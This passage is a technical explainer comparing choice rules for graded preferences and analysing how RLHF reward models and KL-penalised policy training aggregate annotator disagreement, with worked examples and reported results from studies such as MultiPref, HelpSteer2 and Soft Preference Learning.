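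It also lists consistency when the menu contains clones, which are exact copies of an action. Suppose we add a copy of z to example B. The lottery still gives x a probability of 1/3 and y a probability of 1/2, and z and its copy share the remaining 1/6. Under the sum-of-differences rule, y and z were tied, but adding the copy gives y a sum of 0.6 and z a sum of 0.2, so y becomes the only choice.

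Orlovsky's rule chose w, the action added to example B that loses to all the others by 0.1. A maximal lottery also avoids this awkward result, because it gives w a probability of zero.

Voting theorists mix maximal lotteries with other rules to limit "metric distortion", or how much farther from the voters the chosen candidate can be than the best candidate. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* reports that every earlier rule with a distortion below 3 mixes an exact or approximate maximal lottery with another rule.

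A lottery is harder to justify for a single decision. Whatever the agent draws in example B, another action beats it, and with probability 1/6 the agent draws z, which loses to y by 0.4. A group might accept the draw as a fair way to settle a cycle, but an agent deciding alone may prefer y, which loses to only one action, by 0.2. The probabilities matter more when an agent makes the same choice many times. Developers can also train a policy towards a maximal lottery, since a policy already assigns probabilities to actions.

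### The comparison of nine rules

Barrett, Pattanaik and Salles compared nine rules in their 1990 paper, which considered only connected relations. According to Bouyssou, all nine rules score each action and choose the one with the highest score.

The scores in the paper include three kinds of sum. The agent can choose the action with the highest total of margins, the highest total of entries in its favour, or the lowest total of entries against it. All three give the same choice if the two entries for each pair add up to 1. They differ in example C, where the entries in favour total 2.3 for d and 1.7 for f, which favours d, but the entries against total 1.4 for d and 1.2 for f, which favours f. The margins total 0.9 for d and 0.5 for f, which favours d.

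Orlovsky's rule did well on max-min transitive relations, whereas some of the other rules violate γ2 even there, as Bouyssou reports. It is easy to construct such a case for the sum-of-differences rule by changing the entries in example A:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| **b** | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| **c** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

This table is connected and max-min transitive. Action a beats both other actions, b by 0.05 and c by 0.40. But its margins sum to 0.45 and b's sum to 0.65, so the sum-of-differences rule chooses b from the full menu.

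Orlovsky's rule ignores the sizes of the margins on all max-min transitive relations, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it makes the best use of graded preferences. Bouyssou's characterisation implies that any rule that chooses differently from Orlovsky's on some acyclic table must violate strict dominance, weak dominance, α2 or γ2. Low thresholds violate strict dominance, and the sum-of-differences rule violates α2 and γ2. A comparison based on such conditions will favour a rule that uses only the directions of the margins, even if their sizes contain information that the agent cares about.

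Bouyssou also notes that it is far from obvious what rational choice from fuzzy preferences means, as the 1990 paper acknowledges. Researchers have since proposed further rules and conditions. *Interrelationships among fuzzy preference-based choice functions and significance of rationality conditions* (Shekar and Kulshreshtha, 2000) reviews how they are related and uses examples to test the intuitions behind them.

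### The choices side by side

| Rule | Example A | Example B | Example C | What the rule uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, α = 0.4 | a, b | y | d, f | Whether each entry reaches α |
| Threshold, α = 0.6 | nothing | nothing | nothing | Whether each entry reaches α |
| Min in favour | a | y | d, f | The order of the entries |
| Orlovsky's rule | a | y | f | The directions of the margins and, if there is no pairwise winner, their order |
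| Copeland | a | x, y, z | d, f, g | The directions of the margins |
| Sum of differences | b | y, z | d | The total of each action's margins |
| Baldwin's procedure | a | y | f | The totals, recalculated after each removal |
| Maximal lottery | a | x 1/3, y 1/2, z 1/6 | d 1/12, f 2/3, g 1/4 | The directions of the margins and, if there is no pairwise winner, their ratios |

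## How reward models turn comparisons into scores

In example A, the sum-of-differences rule chooses b even though the panel prefers a to b. A reward model trained on the same panel's comparisons can do this too, for much the same reason.

Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and say which is better. From these comparisons, the reward model learns to give each response a score, called its **reward**. Before developers use the rewards to train the chatbot's policy, degrees of preference can disappear when an annotator gives a yes-or-no label, when developers merge several annotators' labels, and when they fit one score to each response.

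### From a leaning to a label

An annotator clicks the same button whether one answer seems slightly better or far better. *Beyond the Binary* argues that these binary choices do not capture users' aggregate preferences. According to the paper, users are likely to disagree when a prompt has several correct answers or when the two responses are paraphrases of each other.

If many people label the same pair, the proportion of labels for each response gives a degree of preference. But a pair may get only one label. If one judge, drawn at random from the panel in example A, compares a with b, there is a 45% chance that the label favours b. Whichever response the judge prefers is recorded as 1 and the other as 0, so the record doesn't include the proportion. A model can still learn it from many similar pairs. For example, a model trained on thousands of comparisons between short and long answers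 can learn that 55% of the labels favour the short one.

When several annotators label each pair, developers often keep only the majority verdict. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets whose publishers had previously released only merged labels.

Merging labels by majority vote is reasonable if one response really is better and annotators sometimes make mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, their majority is right 78% of the time. But if 55 people like short answers and 45 like long ones, nobody has made a mistake, and a majority vote still turns the split into 1 to 0, the same result as for 95 to 5.

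### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use the **Bradley–Terry model**, which assumes that the probability of preferring x to y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as r(x) moves further above r(y). To fit the model, developers look for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. In practice they minimise the sum, over all labels, of

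−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

With only two responses and many unmerged labels, this preserves the degree of preference. If a share p of the labels favours x, the best fit makes σ(r(x) − r(y)) equal to p, so the reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds:

| Share preferring x | Reward of x minus reward of y |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
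| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

The reward difference determines the share. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, make the same point about synonyms. If a writer hardly cares which of two words appears in a sentence, the Bradley–Terry model predicts close to an even split. That split may still be lost later, during policy training, so that the trained policy uses one of the words nearly every time.

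With three or more responses, rewards can't always reproduce every pairwise share. Three responses have three shares but only two independent reward differences, and ten responses have 45 shares but only nine independent differences. The rewards can reproduce every share only if the log-odds add up along each chain. In example A, a is ahead of b by 0.20 on the log-odds scale and b is ahead of c by 2.94, so a should be ahead of c by 3.14, a share of 96%, but the actual share is 55%.

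In their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe converting pairwise preferences into separate rewards as an approximation that discards relational information. They add that real preferences violate the model's assumptions, for example by forming cycles.

### Fitting example A

Suppose annotators compare each pair in example A equally often, and the labels match the shares in the table. At the best fit, each action's predicted shares against its two rivals must add up to the same total as its observed shares:

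- For a: σ(r(a) − r(b)) + σ(r(a) − r(c)) = 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- For b: σ(r(b) − r(a)) + σ(r(b) − r(c)) = 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40
- For c: σ(r(c) − r(a)) + σ(r(c) − r(b)) = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50

Only the differences between rewards matter, so we can set their average to zero. The rewards are then about 0.59 for b, 0.15 for a and −0.74 for c. Action b is 0.44 above a, and a is 0.89 above c.

| Comparison | Observed share | Predicted share | Observed minus predicted |
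|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| b over c | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| c over a | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The fitted model predicts that 61% of the panel prefer b to a, but 55% actually prefer a to b. More data in the same proportions would not correct this, because the rewards already fit as well as any three numbers can. The errors are equal and form a balanced cycle, so they cancel in each action's total. The sum-of-differences rule leaves out the same kind of cycle.

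In example B, the fit gives y and z equal rewards, 0.41 above x. It predicts that 60% prefer y to x, although 60% actually prefer x to y. Its predictions for all the comparisons in the original cycle are off by 0.20, and nothing in the rewards shows that there was a cycle.

In example A, merging the labels before fitting the model puts a first instead of b. If a majority vote decides each pair, a beats both rivals and b beats c, so b ranks second and c last. The model then has no best fit, because moving the rewards further apart always makes labels of 0 and 1 more probable. Developers have to stop training at some point or add a penalty for large rewards.

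The ranking also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared b with c less than one-seventh as often as each of the other pairs, a would rank above b even with unmerged labels. At exactly one-seventh, a and b would tie. The panel's preferences would be the same in every case, so interpreting the rewards requires knowing how the developers chose the pairs.

### Why the order is the Borda order

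With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted rewards always rank responses by their total share of wins. To see why, we can write the condition for the best fit for any response x as

sum over all y of p(x, y) = sum over all y of σ(r(x) − r(y))

Here p(x, y) is the observed share that prefers x to y. We can include x itself in both sums by counting a comparison of x with itself as 1/2. The right-hand side is then the same increasing function of r(x) for every response. A response with a higher reward therefore has a higher total on both sides, and the left-hand total gives the Borda order.

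Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), using a penalty on large rewards to guarantee that a best fit exists. The penalty adds another term that increases with r(x), so it does not affect the order. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any reward. A neural network trained on a limited dataset meets these conditions only roughly.

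Siththaranjan and colleagues focus mainly on **hidden context**, which is anything that affects an annotator's answer but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, a passing mood, or the instruction to judge helpfulness instead of harmlessness. Two annotators may give opposite labels for good reasons, but the model receives only the same two responses with conflicting labels. They show that fitting the model combines these labels by the Borda rule, even though nobody chose that rule.

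One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and harms low-income students considerably.

Suppose that if the answer covers the grant, 80% of users lose 1 point and the other 20% gain 10 points. Covering it is worth an average of 1.2 points per user (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of the labels favor the answer that omits it, so the fitted reward model scores the answer that covers it 1.39 lower. If users instead rated each answer accurately on this scale, fitting the ratings by least squares would recover the average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally.

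#### Annotators who misreport

The Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In example A, 50 judges rank a first, b second and c third. If 31 of them pretended to prefer c to b, b would fall from 140 Borda points to 109 and c would rise from 50 to 81. Their favourite, a, would still have 110 points and would now get the highest reward. Ordinary annotators are unlikely to plan this, but an organised group with a stake in the chatbot's answers might.

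#### Different panels with the same comparisons

Even a complete table of pairwise shares does not determine how the annotators rank the actions. Suppose a second panel has 50 judges who rank the actions a, b, c, 40 who rank them b, c, a, 5 who rank them b, a, c, and 5 who rank them c, a, b. Its pairwise shares are identical to those in example A, but five of its judges put c first, while nobody on the first panel does. Raheja and Pochhi cite a more general result that identifying the mix of annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise comparisons are not enough.

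### Preferences close to 0 or 1

The Bradley–Terry model can predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If annotators compare x with y and y with z, the model multiplies the odds that x beats y by the odds that y beats z to get the odds that x beats z. This is useful when there are too many pairs to compare, but some of the predictions are fragile.

Suppose that 99% of annotators prefer x to y, and 99% also prefer z to y. The model gives x and z equal rewards and predicts an even split between them. If the share preferring x to y rises to 99.9%, the odds rise from 99:1 to 999:1, and the prediction for x over z jumps from 50% to 91%. With 1,000 labels comparing x and y, changing nine would be enough to cause this jump. If both shares had started at 60%, the same rise of 0.9 percentage points would have moved the prediction only from 50% to about 51%.

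The ratio between a small change in the predicted share for x over z and the change in p(x, y) that causes it is

p(x, z)(1 − p(x, z)) / [p(x, y)(1 − p(x, y))]

The denominator approaches zero as p(x, y) approaches 0 or 1. When p(x, y) is 99% and the predicted split between x and z is even, the ratio is about 25.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses this sensitivity for the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to rankings, the Plackett–Luce model. It also finds the effect in language models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper concludes that developers face a trade-off between representing dominant preferences and keeping the model robust. Training on rankings of three or more responses might help. The analysis assumes a model follows the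 formulas exactly, which trained language models usually do not, and it does not cover cyclic preferences.

Merging labels can make this problem worse, because it turns every share except an exact tie into 0 or 1. A 55 to 45 split among annotators then has the same effect on the fit as unanimous agreement. Comparing x and z directly would make the fit less fragile, since it would no longer rely only on how both did against y.

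### How often annotators disagree, and why

This matters little if annotators nearly always agree. Zhang and colleagues checked two datasets for disagreement. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the differences between scores as preferences.

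Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, MultiPref scored 0.27 and HelpSteer2 scored 0.39.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four groups: unclear prompts, response style, refusals and errors. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. These were the most common causes, and one pair can have several:

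| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user, for example, asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither response is wrong, and people who want different amounts of detail will disagree about which is better.

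Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's individual preferences, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in another dataset, HH-RLHF, and that much of this variation is thought to be random error. Both views could be right, since the datasets differ.

The evidence for these causes is also indirect, because the researchers inferred them from the responses instead of asking the annotators. If two responses differ in length and one annotator clicks carelessly, the disagreement can look like a difference in taste. Showing annotators the same pairs again would help to tell carelessness from taste, since a careless annotator would often change her answer.

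### What trained reward models do with divided pairs

An ideal reward model would give a larger reward difference to pairs on which annotators agree than to pairs on which they disagree. To test whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained some from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, once on merged labels and once on all the individual labels. They then used pairs not seen in training to measure the probability that each Bradley–Terry model gave to its higher-scored response being preferred. This probability is always at least 0.5, and a value of 0.8 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4.

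**MultiPref**

| Test pairs | Number | Merged labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Agreed tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Diverging | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Sharply diverging | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| All test pairs | 500 | 0.762 | 0.647 |

A pair counts as an agreed preference if no annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected. In the sharply diverging pairs, a subset of the diverging ones, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

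The model trained on merged labels gave slightly more decisive scores to pairs where annotators disagreed than to pairs where they agreed. Training on all labels made the scores less decisive for both groups, but the two remained nearly equal, at 0.663 and 0.669.

For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained regression models, which predict the annotators' scores directly. The last two columns give the average difference between the two predicted scores, so they are not probabilities.

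**HelpSteer2**

| Test pairs | Number | Bradley–Terry, merged | Bradley–Terry, all | Regression, merged | Regression, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 298 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Agreed tie | 117 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Diverging | 147 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.573 |
| Sharply diverging | 69 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| All test pairs | 576 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.565 |

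The models did a little better here, giving somewhat smaller differences to diverging pairs than to agreed preferences. The regression models also gave much smaller differences to ties, but both gave their largest differences to sharply diverging pairs, where a large difference is least appropriate.

The correct prediction for a diverging pair depends on how the annotators split. If three of four prefer one response, a Bradley–Terry model should predict 0.75, not 0.5. The more serious problem is that predictions for agreed preferences were no higher, or only slightly higher, than those for diverging ones. If nobody preferred the other response, the prediction should be close to 1.

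This is consistent with the earlier point that the Bradley–Terry model preserves the odds for a single pair with many labels. Here the test pairs were new, so the model had to predict from the text alone how people's preferences would split. It was trained on only a few labels per pair, and a single score for each response cannot directly represent that some people love it and others hate it.

### Rewards with a spread

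One remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this **distributional preference learning**. They tested it on a mix of comparisons, some made for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. The predicted spread was large where the two aims conflicted. Penalising responses with a large spread made the model much less likely to prefer "jailbroken" responses, the harmful help a chatbot gives when a user has tricked it.

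Zhang and colleagues developed a reward model that also uses ties and distinguishes slight from significant preferences. It gives each response a mean reward and a variance, and treats an annotator's label as depending on the difference between two rewards, one drawn from each response's distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The model trains on the proportion of annotators who gave each label.

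Suppose two pairs of responses both have a mean difference of 0.5 in favour of the first response. In one pair the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, and in the other it has a standard deviation of 3:

| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First response significantly better | 2% | 37% |
| First response slightly better | 48% | 13% |
| Tie | 48% | 13% |
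| Second response slightly better | 2% | 12% |
| Second response significantly better | 0% | 25% |

In the first pair, nearly everyone thinks the responses are equal or the first response is slightly better. In the second pair, most people have strong views but disagree about which response is better. A model that gives each response only its mean reward would treat the two pairs alike.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers treated a small reward difference as the sign of disagreement for models with single scores.

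| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

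Accuracy is the share of annotators' preferences that a model predicts correctly. The earlier method is from Siththaranjan and colleagues. On each dataset, the best distributional model has an AUROC about 0.16 higher than the better Bradley–Terry model, with little or no loss of accuracy.

On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry models scored below 0.5, so a small reward difference was, if anything, a sign of agreement. Size alone did not solve the problem in two larger public reward models, which scored 0.494 (27 billion parameters) and 0.400 (70 billion).

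An AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648 is still modest. A developer who used such a model to flag divisive pairs for human review would miss many of them and flag many that are not divisive. But the model costs far less than asking several people about every pair, and it captures some information about disagreement, while the single scores captured almost none.

#### Separate models for separate groups

Developers could also train several reward models. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried this in a small simulation with 60 artificial raters. Twenty preferred concise responses, twenty detailed ones and twenty technical ones. One reward model trained on all their comparisons predicted 46.9% of preferences correctly. When they sorted the data into three clusters and trained a model on each, accuracy rose to 67.9%. The gap between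 the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The simulation shows that averaging can fail badly when groups want opposite things. It is weaker evidence about real annotators, who do not fall into three distinct groups. It is also not good evidence for the paper's claim that averaging favours majorities, because all three groups of raters were the same size.

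### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare responses, especially when testing new chatbots. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model used this way declares more ties when people disagree. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where people agreed on the better response and 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 64.6% of pairs where people agreed and 57.3% where they disagreed, but in 65.0% of the pairs with the sharpest disagreement.

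When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, and the rest were ties. Among refusals, it preferred those that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek help over those that only said the chatbot could not comply.

It also gave lower scores to responses that asked the user what an unclear prompt meant (6.94 out of 10 on average) than to responses that covered several interpretations (8.48). Asking may be better if a wrong guess would have serious consequences and the user can answer in a few words.

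To see how much this affects a benchmark, the researchers used their distributional model to find the most divisive 5% of prompts in WildBench, which uses real users' requests. They read all 50 and found 21 that involved a choice between complying and refusing. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six other cases, a chatbot had asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different response in five of them.

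Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and a preference for compliance is not always wrong, since some refusals are unnecessary. But a chatbot trained to refuse whenever a substantial minority considers a request unsafe would lose points on this benchmark for following that policy consistently. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability or scoring them separately. Scoring them separately still lets developers see how a chatbot handles requests on which people disagree.

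## How policies turn scores into actions

In example A, the fitted reward for b is 0.44 higher than for a, which means a predicted 61% of the panel prefer b. A policy trained on those rewards may produce b nearly all the time. How far above 61% it goes depends mainly on one training setting.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers start with a **reference policy**, usually a language model that can already follow instructions, and train a copy of it to earn higher rewards. If reward were the only aim, the copy could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a **KL penalty** and look for the policy π that maximises

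average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. A smaller β allows π to differ more from π_ref.

If the policy can give any response any probability, the best one is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can use the formula to replace r(y) in the objective, which then becomes

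β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second term is never positive and is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

For two responses, Z cancels out of the odds:

π*(x)/π*(y) = π_ref(x)/π_ref(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the share that prefers x. The last factor is therefore (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), so training raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues prove an equivalent result and report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which gives a power between 10 and 100.

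If the reference gives x and y equal probability, the trained policy produces x this often:

| Share preferring x | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β = 1, the policy reproduces the panel's split. With β = 0.1, it turns an 80 to 20 split into odds of about a million to one (4^10).

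The formula works for any number of responses. In example A, with a uniform reference, the probabilities are:

| Action | Judges who rank it first | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 55% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| b | 45% | 52.5% | 98.8% |
| c | 0% | 13.8% | 0.0002% |

The reward model already scores b slightly higher than a, although 55 of the 100 judges prefer a. Policy training then makes the policy choose b almost always. Increasing β makes the policy choose b less often, but b still remains more likely than a.

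#### The reference and the scale of the rewards

A reference policy that strongly favors one response can outweigh the rewards. If it gave a probability of 99% to response a and 1% to response b, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of b by about 83, but b's probability would still be only 46%. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

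The policy depends on the rewards only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Whether a β of 0.1 is a strong or weak penalty therefore depends on the reward scale. The table above assumes that reward differences equal log-odds, but a real reward model may produce much smaller differences.

Sharpening also amplifies errors in the rewards. In example B, the fitted rewards of y and z are equal, so with β = 0.1 each gets 49.6% and x gets 0.9%. If an error raised y's reward by 0.1, y would be 2.7 times as likely as z. With β = 0.01, the same error would make y about 22,000 times as likely as z.

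### No penalty, and only the most probable response

As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. Raheja and Pochhi state this as a theorem on "preference collapse" and note that the resulting policy ignores minority preferences. In this limit, a reward lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10. Similarly, Orlovsky's rule ignores the size of a pairwise winner's leads.

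Degrees of preference can also be lost after training, when someone uses the policy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its operator can either sample each token according to its probability or always take the most probable one. With β = 1, the policy in example A gives response b a probability of 52.5%, but an operator who always took the most probable response would get b every time.

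Until that step, the rewards are still recoverable from the policy. Reversing the formula gives

r(x) − r(y) = β × log[(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) / (π*(y)/π_ref(y))]

In example A with β = 0.1, b is 83 times as likely as a, and 0.1 × log 83 recovers the reward difference of 0.44. DPO uses the same relationship to train a policy directly on comparisons. But a user can't see the probabilities. With an 80 to 20 preference and β = 0.1, she would have to read about a million responses to see the less popular one once.

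#### When the labels are unanimous

If every label favours x, the Bradley–Terry rewards have no best fit and the gap between them keeps growing, so no fixed β can stop the policy from collapsing onto x if training continues long enough. Replacing divided labels with the majority choice does extra harm here because it makes every label favour the same option.

Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which was designed to reduce this overfitting. For each label, it penalises the square of the difference between 1 and

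β × log[(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) / (π(other)/π_ref(other))]

If a share p of the labels favours x over y, the average penalty is smallest when training multiplies the odds of x over y by exp((2p − 1)/β), where 2p − 1 is the margin of x over y. When the labels are unanimous, this factor is exp(1/β), which is large but finite (about 22,000 for β = 0.1).

When there are several responses and every pair is compared equally often, IPO fits one score per response to the table of margins by least squares. Each score is the action's sum of margins divided by the number of actions, as before. In example A, b's score is 0.20 above a's, so with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference the policy gives b 87.9%, a 11.9% and c 0.2%. IPO sharpens the preference less than the Bradley–Terry model does here, but still puts b ahead of a.

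### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, which seems odd when removing the penalty makes the loss complete. The explanation is that the penalty does two jobs. It can be written as

KL(π, π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

Here H(π) is the policy's **entropy**, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy produces responses that are improbable under the reference. Lowering β to let the policy improve on the reference therefore also weakens the reward for variety.

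(Raheja and Pochhi attribute a similar loss of variety, "mode collapse", to overly strong KL penalties, but this conflicts with their own theorem. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so it produces a collapsed policy only if the reference had already collapsed.)

**Soft Preference Learning** gives the two terms separate weights. The policy maximises

average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

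and the best one is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α). Setting α = β gives ordinary training. With α = 1 and a uniform reference, a preference of 80 to 20 produces a policy that gives the responses 80% and 20%.

The same approach works for some questions with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to rankings fit these preferences, ordinary training with β = 0.1 gives the minimum wage a probability of about 99.996%, while setting α = 1 restores the survey's proportions.

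#### Why not just raise the temperature?

Raising a language model's **temperature** makes its output more varied by flattening the probabilities of the next token. But because the flattening is applied to each token separately, it can change which complete response is most likely.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. "Yes" has three possible continuations, with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and "No" has only one. The most likely complete answer is "Yes" with the 80% continuation, at 48%, ahead of "No" at 40%. Raising the token temperature from 1 to 2 lowers that "Yes" answer to 32% and raises "No" to 45%, which makes "No" the most likely complete answer.

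The ratio α/β in Soft Preference Learning acts like a temperature for complete responses, so changing it doesn't change their order. Setting it to 2 in this example gives 38% and 35%.

#### What the experiments found

Slocum and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on a dataset of chat preferences. They generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO on three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and it was best on six when compared with a wider set of sampling methods. Its quality still fell as diversity rose, but it did not produce mostly nonsense even at high settings, whereas DPO did at high token temperatures.

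They also tested whether variety helps a model solve hard mathematics problems when it can make many attempts. Suppose 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another. With β = 0.1, a policy that started by using both equally often would try the second technique 1.7% of the time. If a problem can be solved only with that technique, the policy would have an 84% chance of never trying it in ten attempts.

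For these tests, the researchers sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. These are the percentages for the hardest problems in two collections, GSM8K and MATH:

| Method | GSM8K, 1 sample | GSM8K, 128 samples | MATH, 1 sample | MATH, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 0.9% | 28.0% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
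| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 0.8% | 29.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 0.9% | 31.9% |

The best setting solved about 10 percentage points more of the hard GSM8K problems than DPO, but a slightly higher setting did worse than DPO. DPO did best on medium problems at every number of samples, and did much better on easy problems with a single sample. Variety is useful here because someone can check the answers and keep a correct one. An agent that gets only one attempt should usually take the approach most likely to work.

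These gains also came from settings that restore very little of the original preference. With the experiment's β of 0.1, a ratio of 1.2 means α = 0.12, and an 80 to 20 preference would still become 99.999% to 0.001%. The experiment shows that slightly less sharpening can help, but it doesn't show that proportional policies solve more problems.

On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model overconfident compared with the model it started from. Higher values of α/β brought its stated probabilities closer to how often it was right, while its accuracy stayed similar.

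#### When sharpening helps

Slocum and colleagues concede that giving extra weight to the majority can be useful. They got the best results with settings between ordinary training and proportional representation, and suggest that label noise may explain why performance dropped at high values of α. If disagreement comes from random mistakes, sharpening removes some of them, much as a majority vote does.

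Suppose one of two answers is correct and each label favours the correct one with probability 0.7. A policy with β = 1 would give the wrong answer 30% of the time, but one with β = 0.1 would give it only about once in 4,800 responses. If the same 70 to 30 split reflected two groups with different tastes, the policy with β = 0.1 would almost never produce what the smaller group wants. The formula is the same in both cases, so a developer has to find out why people disagreed before choosing β.

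### When a policy can no longer take the other side

A policy that nearly always favours one view by default may be harmless if users can easily ask for another. Someone who tells a chatbot she is vegan, for example, may not mind that its usual recipes contain meat. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models can still adopt a requested perspective when further training pushes them towards one side. They call this ability **steerability**, and use **default collapse** for a concentration on one perspective in ordinary use.

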